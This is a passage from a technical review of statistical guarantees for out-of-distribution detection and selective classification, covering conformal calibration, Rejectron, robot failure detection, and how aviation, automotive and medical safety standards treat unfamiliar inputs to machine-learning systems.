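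In the 1,695 test cases with substantial drift and at most 10% OOD inputs, CDC kept the false alarm rate below the target every time, with an average of 4.2%. In the median case, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as an oracle threshold, the one a developer would choose if they knew all the current ID scores.

Balachandran also proves a limit on how much detection CDC gives up. Write a for the target false-alarm rate, α for the OOD fraction, α′ for the upper bound on it that the method uses, and e for the sampling margin. The detection rate is below that of the oracle threshold by at most

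(f/m) · (a · α′ + (1 − a) · α + 2e).

Here f is the highest density of OOD scores in the range between the two thresholds, and m is the lowest density of the stream's scores in the same range. With a = 0.1, α = α′ = 0.05 and unlimited data, the limit is 0.05 · f/m. If OOD scores are concentrated in that range, so that f is ten times m, the method may lose up to 50 percentage points.

This bounds detection, but a developer cannot derive a bound on misses from it without knowing more about Q. The value of f depends on the OOD scores, and even the oracle threshold may miss most aeroplanes if the score is poor.

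CDC needs an upper limit on the OOD fraction, as Liu and colleagues' algorithm does. An organisation can set this limit by policy, for example by designing for at most 5% contamination. Otherwise CDC estimates it from the stream, and the guarantee depends on a further condition that nobody can check without labels.

### Drift and contamination can look the same

Balachandran's impossibility theorem explains why some such condition is unavoidable. Suppose that 10% of the original cats and dogs score above a certain line, and that in a new stream of 1,000 photographs 145 do. There are two possible explanations:

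- The stream contains only cats and dogs, but they have drifted, and 14.5% of them now score above the line.
- The cats and dogs have not changed. There are 950 of them, of which 95 score above the line, and 50 OOD inputs have joined them. All 50 score above the line, with the same distribution of scores as the 95.

The scores follow the same distribution in both cases, so a method without labels must behave in the same way. If it has to keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, it can flag only 100 of the 145. In the second case, it then catches on average 100/145, or 69%, of the OOD inputs. In general, the highest detection rate it can guarantee is

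a / (α + a · (1 − α)).

For a = 0.1, this is 92% when one input in a hundred is OOD, 53% when one in ten is, and 18% when half are. Someone who could see the labels would flag all 50 OOD inputs in the second case without exceeding the limit on false alarms.

The theorem concerns a worst case, in which OOD inputs have exactly the same scores as unusual ID inputs. Balachandran notes that the OOD inputs in the benchmarks are far from this, so methods can do better on them. The theorem also does not rule out every bound on misses. A detector that flagged all 145 photographs would catch every OOD input in the second case, but would raise too many false alarms in the first. Liu and colleagues avoid this dilemma by assuming that P has not changed, which excludes the first case.

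### Asking people for labels

Labels remove the ambiguity between drift and contamination and greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), a person labels every input that the detector flags and a random 20% of those it accepts, throughout deployment. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, to make up for the unchecked ones. The system estimates the miss rate from these labels and chooses a threshold at which the estimate plus a safety margin is at most the limit, here 5%. ASAT also retrains the score on the OOD inputs that people have found, whereas an earlier system, in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), adjusted only the threshold.

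Yamada and colleagues prove that for a fixed Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate stays within the limit at all times once enough OOD labels have arrived. The detector starts by flagging every input for people to look at, so the miss rate is within the limit early on too.

The theorem's margin would make this stage long. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the margin falls to 5% only after people have labelled about 33,000 OOD inputs. If one input in five is OOD, they would have to label about 164,000 inputs in total before the detector could accept any on its own.

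The theorem does not cover the experiments, because they use a smaller margin with hand-tuned constants and estimate misses partly from data that also trained the score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the miss rate still stayed below 5% while the OOD source was fixed. After 50,000 inputs, Yamada and colleagues switched the OOD source from a mixture of digits, house numbers and textures to photographs more like CIFAR-10. The miss rate then exceeded the limit until the system adapted. Switching in the other direction did not push the miss rate over the limit.

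In another test, the version that retrained its score exceeded the limit by more than the version with a fixed score, because it had specialised in the old source, much as Lee and Kang's linear rule had.

### Calibrating on known unsafe examples

If developers already have examples of what they want to catch, they can apply the rank argument from the first section to those examples instead of ID data. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2021) does this for a system that warns drivers. A simulator predicts where the surrounding cars will be, and a situation counts as unsafe if another car actually comes too close.

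Suppose the developers have recorded 19 situations that became unsafe. For each one, the simulator predicts the distance to the nearest car, and the developers set the system to warn whenever the predicted distance is no larger than the largest of these 19 predictions. If the next unsafe situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its predicted distance exceeds all 19 with probability at most 1/20, so the system misses at most 5% of unsafe situations on average. An inaccurate simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it leads to more unnecessary warnings.

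So few examples are enough because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. For continuous predictions, about one in seven teams using this method with 19 examples would get a system that misses more than 10%. With 59 examples, 95% of teams would get a miss rate below 5%.

Luo and colleagues also point out that misses may be correlated. They think this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet, because many of its cars could fail at once. In their tests on two driving datasets, misses were not highly correlated.

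This is a true bound on missed alarms, and it needs far less data than Liu and colleagues' method. But it covers only the kinds of danger in the recordings, in the same proportions, so a bound computed from nineteen near-collisions with cars does not cover a horse on the road.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a guarantee for robots under the same kind of assumption, but calibrates on whole demonstrations instead of single images. If a new demonstration is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the monitor detects, with a chosen probability, every moment in it at which a given condition holds.

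Other researchers have no failure data, so they bound only false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that guaranteeing the monitor detects failures requires either assumptions about the OOD situations or examples of failure for calibration. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) assumes no access to failure data, so its guarantee also covers only false alarms.

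Calibrating on failures is not enough if conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses robots whose failures in deployment produce different internal signals from those seen during calibration, for instance because the scene or the wording of the instructions has changed. It adds runs with deliberate changes of this kind to the training or calibration data. This improved failure detection in simulation and on real robots, but the researchers acknowledge that detection may still get worse under changes they did not include.

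### A bound that measures the opposite error

*PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2022) appears to bound misses without any OOD data. Its detector uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that here compresses each image into 16 numbers and learns a probability distribution θ over them. It accepts an image if those numbers lie where the encodings of 200 calibration images are dense enough.

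They want to bound the probability that an accepted input is OOD. As they note, this would require samples from the distribution of OOD inputs, which they consider infeasible to learn. Their algorithm instead draws N samples from θ, counts the r samples that the detector rejects, and computes an upper bound ε from r, N and the desired confidence.

But θ represents the ID data. The count therefore estimates the probability that the detector rejects an input, given that the input resembles ID data. This is a false-alarm rate. The probability they want is the reverse conditional, which by Bayes' rule is

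α · Q(A) / (α · Q(A) + (1 − α) · P(A)).

The algorithm provides information about P(A) at most, and it uses neither α nor Q(A). In the experiment, the detector rejected about 4.3% of the samples, so take P(A) = 0.957, and suppose one input in ten is OOD. The probability that an accepted input is OOD is then 0 if the detector catches every OOD input and 10.4% if it misses them all. The algorithm returns the same bound in both cases, about 4.3% for a large N. A detector that rejected 4.3% of all inputs at random would also get this bound.

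Even as a bound on false alarms, the result applies only to samples from the VAE. Real images may behave differently, as they did with the probabilistic circuit in the first section.

There is also an error in the formula. Prashant and Easwaran reduce r by 2.75% because they expect that share of the rejections to be mistakes. As N grows, the bound therefore settles below the rejection rate it is supposed to exceed. For a million samples, the formula gives 0.0431, while the observed rate was 0.0432. (The paper prints the bound as 0.0433.)

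The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator. The ID data were 1,600 images of one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions, and images showing rain, low light or a different stretch of road counted as OOD. As N rose from 100 to a million, the bound fell from 0.414 to 0.0433. In 500 further trials at each of four confidence levels, the observed rejection rate exceeded the bound less often than the confidence level allowed. At one level, it did so in 3.8% of trials, when 25% was allowed.

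These trials compare the bound with the share of VAE samples that the detector rejects. The paper shows several of the rainy and dark images but does not report how many the detector accepted, and that number is needed to test a bound on misses.

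## Guaranteeing few wrong answers instead of detection

Some researchers try to guarantee only that few of the accepted inputs get a wrong answer, whatever the test distribution, instead of trying to flag every OOD input. They use a selective classifier, which may abstain instead of giving a label. The classifier may accept an infrared photograph of a cat if it labels the photograph "cat", which is also allowed when the model's scope defines what counts as OOD.

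### Answering only when all consistent rules agree

The strictest version allows no wrong answers. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes that the correct labels follow an unknown rule from a known class of rules. After training, several rules in the class may still fit every training example. The classifier gives a label only when all of these rules agree on it, and abstains otherwise. The true rule is one of them, so every label the classifier gives is correct.

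Suppose inputs are numbers, and the true label is 0 below some threshold and 1 at or above it. The largest training input labeled 0 is 0.3, and the smallest labeled 1 is 0.6. The threshold could be anywhere between them, so the classifier abstains on inputs in that range. It is right on all other inputs, even x = 1,000, which almost any OOD detector would flag. This holds whatever distribution the test inputs come from.

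All of this depends on the true rule being a threshold. If the label went back to 0 above 10, the classifier would be wrong at 1,000, and a source that always produced 1,000 would make it wrong every time. To allow for this, the developers could use a larger class of rules, which assign label 1 inside some interval and label 0 outside it. This is a safer assumption, but it makes the classifier abstain on more inputs. If the examples with label 1 run from 0.6 to 0.9, the classifier now also abstains on everything above 0.9.

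Suppose a model answers only when all the rules that fit its training data agree about an input. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy can answer more often and still be certain of never being wrong. If two of those rules disagree, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

How often the classifier abstains on ordinary inputs depends on the hypothesis class. For thresholds, the rank argument from conformal calibration bounds this rate. With 999 training examples and one new input from P, the new input can fall in the undecided gap only if, among the 1,000 inputs, it is the highest with label 0 or the lowest with label 1. This happens with probability at most 2/1000.

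The 2 in this calculation is the star number of the class of thresholds. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs on which, starting from some fixed rule in the class, you can change any single input's label without changing the others by switching to another rule in the class. With star number s and n training examples, the same argument limits abstention to s/(n + 1). According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), earlier work showed that the star number fully characterises the best abstention rate that holds for every P.

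For linear classifiers, the star number is infinite in two or more dimensions, and El-Yaniv and Wiener give a worst-case example. They spread P along two arcs that bulge towards each other, with label 0 on one arc and label 1 on the other. For any new point on an arc, some straight line separates the training examples correctly but puts the new point on the wrong side. The classifier therefore abstains on every new input, however many examples it has seen. If P is instead a mixture of finitely many Gaussians, which is less contrived, abstention shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

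They also give a bound for any class of N rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier abstains on at most a fraction (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n of P. For 100 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7%. But a toy network with 100 weights of one byte each has 2^800 possible settings, and with N that large the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit how often the classifier abstains.

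### Using unlabelled test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a few wrong answers so that the learner can answer more often. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q. Q covers all inputs the system receives in use, so it may mix ordinary cats and dogs with other things, and it need not resemble P. The paper does assume that a single rule, from a class with VC dimension V, gives the correct label for every input from both distributions.

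Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts by accepting everything and then narrows the accepted region:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs that are still accepted. "Many" means more than a fraction ε of the whole test set.
3. If there is such a rival, reject every input on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

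The true rule fits the training examples, so it is always a possible rival. If h accepted and misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the search would have continued. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region is therefore fairly simple, and it contains no training examples, so it is unlikely to hold much of P.

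With probability at least 1 − δ over both samples, Rejectron rejects at most a fraction ε of P, and the probability that an input from Q is accepted and gets a wrong answer is at most 2ε, where

ε = √(8V · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

Intervals have VC dimension 2, so with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, Rejectron rejects at most 4.5% of P and gives wrong answers on at most 8.9% of Q.

Intervals also show why the unlabelled test inputs are necessary. Suppose all 1,000 training examples have label 0. The interval with label 1, if there is one, could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between or beside the examples. If a learner without test inputs accepts a gap, the interval might fill that gap and Q might produce inputs only from there. To be safe, the learner would have to reject every gap, and therefore practically all of P.

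With 1,000 test inputs, the learner can reject those in any gap that contains more than 50 of them and answer 0 everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so at most 50 of the answers are wrong. At most 19 gaps can contain more than 50 test inputs each, and the 19 widest gaps together hold only about 9% of a continuous P on average.

The guarantee holds for every Q, but the accepted region depends on Q. In the first section, a source could defeat a fixed region by repeating one bad input. That doesn't work here, because Rejectron chooses its region using a sample that already contains the repeats. If the source changes, the developers have to run the algorithm again on a new unlabelled sample.

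For the same reason, a version of the guarantee holds against attackers. An attacker who knows h and the training data may replace any number of the test inputs, as long as Rejectron receives the altered test set before it selects which inputs to reject. For intervals with the same n and δ, at most 2.7% of the test inputs then get a wrong answer, and Rejectron rejects at most 2.7% of the inputs as they were before the attack.

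Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on images of eight handwritten letters, training on lowercase only. In one test, half of the images were barely altered copies of a few letters that the classifier had got wrong. They trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected any image that clearly looked like a test image. At a suitable threshold, the system rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on what it accepted. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that rejects inputs without using the test set, failed on the copies, but its error rate was only 0.81% when the new images were capital letters.

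The theorem puts no useful limit on rejections under Q. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the share of Q rejected is at most the share of P rejected plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If the two distributions do not overlap, this limit is at least 100%. The lung-scan classifier they mention, trained on data from before 2019, could reject every scan that shows COVID-19 and still satisfy the theorem.

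The bound on errors is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits wrong answers only as a share of all test inputs. If Rejectron accepts only 5% of the test inputs, all of its answers could be wrong without breaking a 5% bound.

### Putting a price on abstention

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces the two separate limits with a single penalty, which is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount c for an abstention. Its algorithm uses the test inputs to choose abstentions that minimize the total penalty in the worst case over all rules that fit the training data.

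In the interval example with c = 0.1, suppose 30 test inputs lie in 30 different gaps. Answering 0 for all of them risks one error, a loss of 1, while abstaining on all of them gives a loss of 3, so the algorithm should answer. If all 30 lie in the same gap, answering risks 30 errors, while abstaining still gives a loss of 3.

The expected cost per test input is at most

c · TV(P, Q) + 2V · log₂(3n) / n.

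With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.1, V = 2 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.016. The second term shrinks roughly as 1/n. Rejectron's bound shrinks only as 1/√n, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no faster rate is possible in general when the errors on Q and the rejections on P have separate limits.

If P and Q do not overlap, the bound is slightly more than c, the loss from abstaining on every input. So for completely unfamiliar inputs, the theorem guarantees only that the system won't do much worse than one that always abstains.

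### Running time, and tests of a whole batch

Rejectron and the min-max algorithm both need a subroutine that finds the rule in the class with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. This is NP-hard even for some simple classes. Developers can use ordinary neural-network training instead, but they lose the guarantee, because failing to find a rival rule does not prove that none exists. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduces the requirement to a subroutine that handles noise in only one of the two labels, and proves that the task requires at least this capability.

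In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner accepts or rejects a whole batch of test inputs. It must accept when P and Q are the same, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have low error on Q. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about P, this is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. When the learner rejects a batch, it has distinguished the test inputs from the training inputs, and their proof combines many such weak distinctions into a rule for single inputs.

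Even linear classifiers are therefore hard to learn in this setting. An efficient method for learning them would also solve a decades-old open problem about learning logical formulas, which researchers widely believe to be intractable. Klivans and colleagues find one way around this: before it receives the test set, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

The other way is to assume a convenient P. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for linear classifiers and several other classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made them much faster for some classes. For logical formulas with s terms over d bits, it cut the running time from about d^√s to about d^(log² s). That result allows any Q but requires the training inputs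 to be uniformly random bit strings. Other results in the paper assume a Gaussian or similarly well-behaved P. Photographs of cats and dogs don't fit any of these assumptions.

These guarantees also deteriorate quickly when no rule in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule is wrong on up to 2% of P and 2% of Q, no learner can guarantee that both the errors on Q and the rejections on P stay below 5%. The upper bounds are much worse. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 1% of each distribution, no rule does better on P, and the learner may reject 5% of P. The bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues then allows wrong answers on 41% of the test inputs:

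0.01 + (0.01 + 0.01) / 0.05 = 0.41.

Developers cannot calculate this figure without labelled test inputs, because it depends on how well a single rule can fit both distributions. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that developers cannot in general determine this from unlabelled data, and offers a sharper bound. That bound still contains the unknown term, which is unavoidable in the worst case, but developers can estimate the other terms.

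The sample sizes alone make Rejectron's guarantee impractical for large networks. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a neural network, bringing ε down to 5% requires about 83 billion labelled training examples and as many test inputs, according to Rejectron's formula. Real networks may need far fewer, but developers can't work out how many from the theorem.

### An aeroplane has no correct label

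All of these results assume that every test input has a correct label that some rule in the class would give it. An aeroplane shown to a cat-dog classifier has no such label. If every rule that fits the training data labels it "dog", even the strictest selective classifier will answer "dog".

The experiments avoid this problem because their unfamiliar inputs still have correct answers. In the letter test, a capital A counts as the same letter as a lowercase a. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) adds a test in which a classifier is trained on the digits 0 to 5, tested on 0 to 9, and has to say whether each digit is even. An 8 is new to this classifier, but "even" is still the correct answer.

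Developers can avoid the problem by changing the question to "is this something other than a cat or a dog?". The correct answer is "no" for every training photograph, just as every label was 0 in the interval example. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this as a useful setting for anomaly detection. If h answers "no" to everything, a wrong answer on an accepted input is a missed detection. The theorem therefore bounds both missed detections and false alarms, without requiring labelled aeroplanes or knowledge of how common aeroplanes are.

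The theorem is consistent with Balachandran's result that drift and contamination can look the same, because it limits false alarms only on the original P. Rejectron may reject any number of drifted cats and dogs without violating that limit.

But if aeroplanes make up 5% of the stream, a bound of 8.9% of all test inputs allows the detector to miss every aeroplane. The developers also need a class of limited complexity that contains the exact boundary that separates cats and dogs from everything else. They cannot confirm this from cat and dog photographs, so they still face the problem of defining O, now as an assumption about the class.

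### Robots that can measure their own failures

A robot can often detect whether it has failed, so developers can directly measure the performance they care about. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, call a distribution of environments OOD if the robot's average cost there is higher than on the training distribution. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and for a grasping robot it is 0 if the robot lifts the object properly and 1 otherwise. A change of lighting that doesn't affect the robot's performance is not OOD under this definition.

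They first train the robot's policy with a method that also gives an upper limit U and a lower limit L on its expected cost on the training distribution. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The robot then tries n new environments, and the detector compares their average cost C with these limits, using the margin γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)):

- If C − γ > U, it reports "OOD".
- If C + γ ≤ L, it reports "within distribution".
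- Otherwise it reports "unknown".

The probability of a wrong "OOD" report is at most δ + δ′, and the same bound holds for a wrong "within distribution" report. Farid and colleagues also describe δ + δ′ as a bound on the probability that a report is wrong given that the detector has made it, but that probability would depend on how common OOD environments are.

This bounds both kinds of error, but only because "unknown" counts as neither. A detector that always reported "unknown" would satisfy the guarantee. An "unknown" report therefore protects a robot only if the robot changes its behavior in response.

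For a robot arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, the paper gives U = 0.1. (The theorem as printed gives at least 0.14 for 500 mugs, so this figure presumably comes from a tighter version.) With δ = 0.01, δ′ = 0.04 and ten new objects, γ is 0.40, and the detector reports "OOD" after six failures. Reporting "within distribution" takes much longer. Because L cannot usefully exceed 0.1, the arm would first need at least 161 grasps without a failure.

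In the experiments, the detector classified bowls as OOD after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. A second set of experiments used a drone that avoids obstacles. In one simulated layout, the drone performed about as well as in training, yet two standard OOD scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets. The detector of Farid and colleagues flagged 0.1%. It also detected the effect of a fan blowing at about 5 metres per second, although the wind was not visible in the drone's depth images. On a real course with narrower gaps between the obstacles, the result was inconclusive after ten flights.

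As in the previous section, the new environments have to come from a fixed source, and the robot has to fail in them before the detector can report anything. Waiting for three failures does little harm if the robot drops bowls, but a lot if it crashes cars. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, which would avoid the crashes but would require a predictor that is reliable in environments unlike its training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead extends Rejectron to robots and other agents that learn by imitating an expert. This lets an agent stop partway through a task when rules that fit its training data disagree about what to do next.

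## What safety certification asks for

Before putting a driverless car or a robot into service, a company usually has to convince assessors that the whole machine is acceptably safe. It most often does this with a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. The engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, work out what each component must do to keep that harm rare, and collect evidence that the component does it.

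In a safety case, an OOD detector is usually a runtime monitor, which checks inputs while the system is running. If it raises an alarm, the car slows down, hands control to a person or switches to a simpler backup.

### From the miss rate to harm

The engineers can estimate how often missed OOD inputs will hurt someone:

rate of harm = rate of OOD encounters × miss rate × chance of harm after a miss.

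In an invented example, a driverless car meets an OOD object once every 1,000 hours, its detector misses 5% of them, and one miss in 100 injures a person. The rate of harm is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, or one injury every two million hours. Without the detector, every OOD object would count as a miss, and the car would injure someone every 100,000 hours. The safety case therefore depends on the detector reducing injuries by a factor of 20.

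That credit depends on the 5% miss rate, which has the weakest evidence behind it. Reviewers can estimate the encounter rate from a random sample of recorded drives, and engineers can study collisions using test objects or simulation. But developers measure the miss rate on whatever OOD inputs they happened to collect. If they can't defend a figure for the inputs the car will meet, the only safe assumption is a 100% miss rate, and the detector gets no credit.

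Multiplying averages can also underestimate harm when the detector misses dangerous inputs more often than harmless ones. Suppose that in a million hours the car meets 990 windblown plastic bags, which are harmless to hit, and 10 people lying in the road, whom it will injure if the detector misses them. A detector that misses 5% of each kind causes half an injury on average, as in the calculation above. A detector that misses 40 bags and all 10 people has the same overall miss rate but causes 10 injuries. The calculation therefore needs the chance of harm for the inputs that the detector misses, and the developers may never have seen those inputs.

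The formula leaves out false alarms, which can also be dangerous if they make the car stop on a motorway. At 30 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 5,400 false alarms an hour. No car could stop for each one, so the engineers would have to combine evidence from many images or lower the false-alarm rate, and either change could alter the miss rate.

### When metrics stand in for safety

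In their review of OOD detection for safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers judge how safely a detector will operate by its accuracy or recall, and treat "in-distribution" and "safe" as the same thing. They object that a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. For the car's camera, 1% is 1,080 images an hour. Thirty errors in a row while a child crosses the road could be fatal, though isolated errors may do no harm.

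They also point out that OOD inputs are often harmless, since a system may cope well with something new. But the engineers wrote the safety case for a particular operational design domain (ODD), so they cannot guarantee safety outside it. A cautious monitor will therefore stop the system in some situations it could have handled.

Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". This is an improvement, but a required detection rate is still incomplete until someone specifies which source of OOD inputs it applies to.

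### What aviation regulators expect

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in the second issue of a concept paper. Assessors judge conventional aircraft software by how carefully its developers worked, and calculate failure probabilities only for hardware. Machine learning is less predictable, so where the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA asks for performance measurements that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur.

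One approach EASA suggests starts from the model's expected error on new data. The usual bounds on this error assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover OOD inputs. For inputs outside the ODD, EASA expects that applicants will need monitoring to detect them, functions that keep the system safe, or both. It says an OOD detector "could be envisaged" for images, but doesn't set a maximum miss rate for one.

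EASA is more demanding about what lies inside the ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, explain that developers have to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that developers get little help in drawing the ODD's boundary, and proposes a method for doing so. Good coverage doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. If the ODD includes fog and excludes snow, the detector can still accept snow even when the developers have dealt with fog.

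For now, EASA limits the risk from machine learning by restricting where companies may use it. It will not at first accept machine-learning components that contain items at the two strictest assurance levels for airborne systems, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so.

The rules are still changing. EASA proposed a set of specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and are the first part of a two-stage proposal. The third issue extends the guidance to AI that operates with little or no human involvement, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

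Industry is writing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

### Cars, medical devices and general AI rules

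For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. Manufacturers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then must argue that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They choose and justify the acceptance criteria themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this kind of argument to AI components.

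Medical-device software follows IEC 62304. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) groups it with the aviation software standard DO-178C because both rely on inspecting the software's structure, for example by reviewing its source code. Inspecting millions of learned weights reveals much less about how a network will behave. In the United States, Food and Drug Administration guidance lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to an AI model if they explain how they will test the changed version.

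Levy and Perl find the same lack of numbers in general AI regulation. Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act require risk management, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, but neither sets an acceptable failure rate or specifies what form the evidence should take. None of the published documents in the table sets a maximum miss rate for OOD inputs.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement for unfamiliar inputs |
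|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 from March 2024; Issue 03 proposed | Coverage of the ODD, with monitoring or other protection outside it |
| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposed in November 2025 | No final text |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | No final text |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Published in 2022 | A documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
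| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Published in 2024 | A documented safety argument for the AI component |
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI models | Final version from December 2024 | A documented plan for testing changed models |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with obligations phased in | Documented risk management and robustness for high-risk systems |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | Voluntary, from 2023 | Risk limits that each organisation sets for itself |

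### Testing for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl want regulators to set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then test the network on randomly disturbed images and compute an upper bound on its failure rate. For their example, an automatic braking system, they use aviation's limit for critical functions, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size needed for 99% confidence, but they do not calculate that size.

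The simplest test would be to run many trials and count the failures. By the same calculation as for the 10,000 flagged aeroplane photographs, showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of driving, 10,000 cars driving nonstop would need more than 52 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours.

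Hoeffding's inequality requires far more. It limits the probability that a sample average falls short of the true average by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 1% with t = 10⁻⁹ gives

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

A computer that tested a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The inequality requires far more images than necessary because it ignores how little the results vary when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative, but at this failure rate it makes their certificate impossible to obtain in practice.

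The method also estimates the failure probability at each test image without waiting for failures. It fits a normal distribution to the network's highest score for a wrong answer and calculates how much of the distribution lies beyond a threshold. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of a few thousand will almost never include a value that far out, so it can't be used to check whether the normal distribution fits there. In one check on a language model, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

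The unit of a failure rate also matters. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image, a camera that takes 30 images a second would fail on about one image every 9,300 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours.

These sample sizes apply only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. Levy and Perl say that their certificate does not cover OOD inputs, and that a runtime monitor must detect when conditions leave the certified range. The certificate therefore relies on a detector whose miss rate it does not bound.

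### Monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An answer counted as correct only if the predicted box closely matched the runway and there were no extra boxes. The network got 20.2% of the test images wrong.

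They then added three monitors. The ODD monitor used position and attitude data to check that the aircraft was within the intended approach path. The OOD monitor checked whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges were within the usual range for the training images. The model-scope monitor, which resembles Outside-the-Box, checked the network's final layer for signs of an error. The table gives the results, recalculated from the published figures.

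| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of the network's errors caught | Correct answers rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 31.1% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the share of errors it caught would match the share of images it rejected. The ODD and OOD monitors caught errors hardly better than chance, while the model-scope monitor did nearly twice as well. With all three in place, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without monitoring.

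Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gains are close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since independent random rejections would add up in much the same way. They have better support for their conclusion that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

In a second experiment, they degraded the test images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness, at three levels of severity. The OOD monitor caught every error on the noisiest images, but only because it rejected all of those images. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor missed 85% of those errors. It rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same share as of the clean ones.

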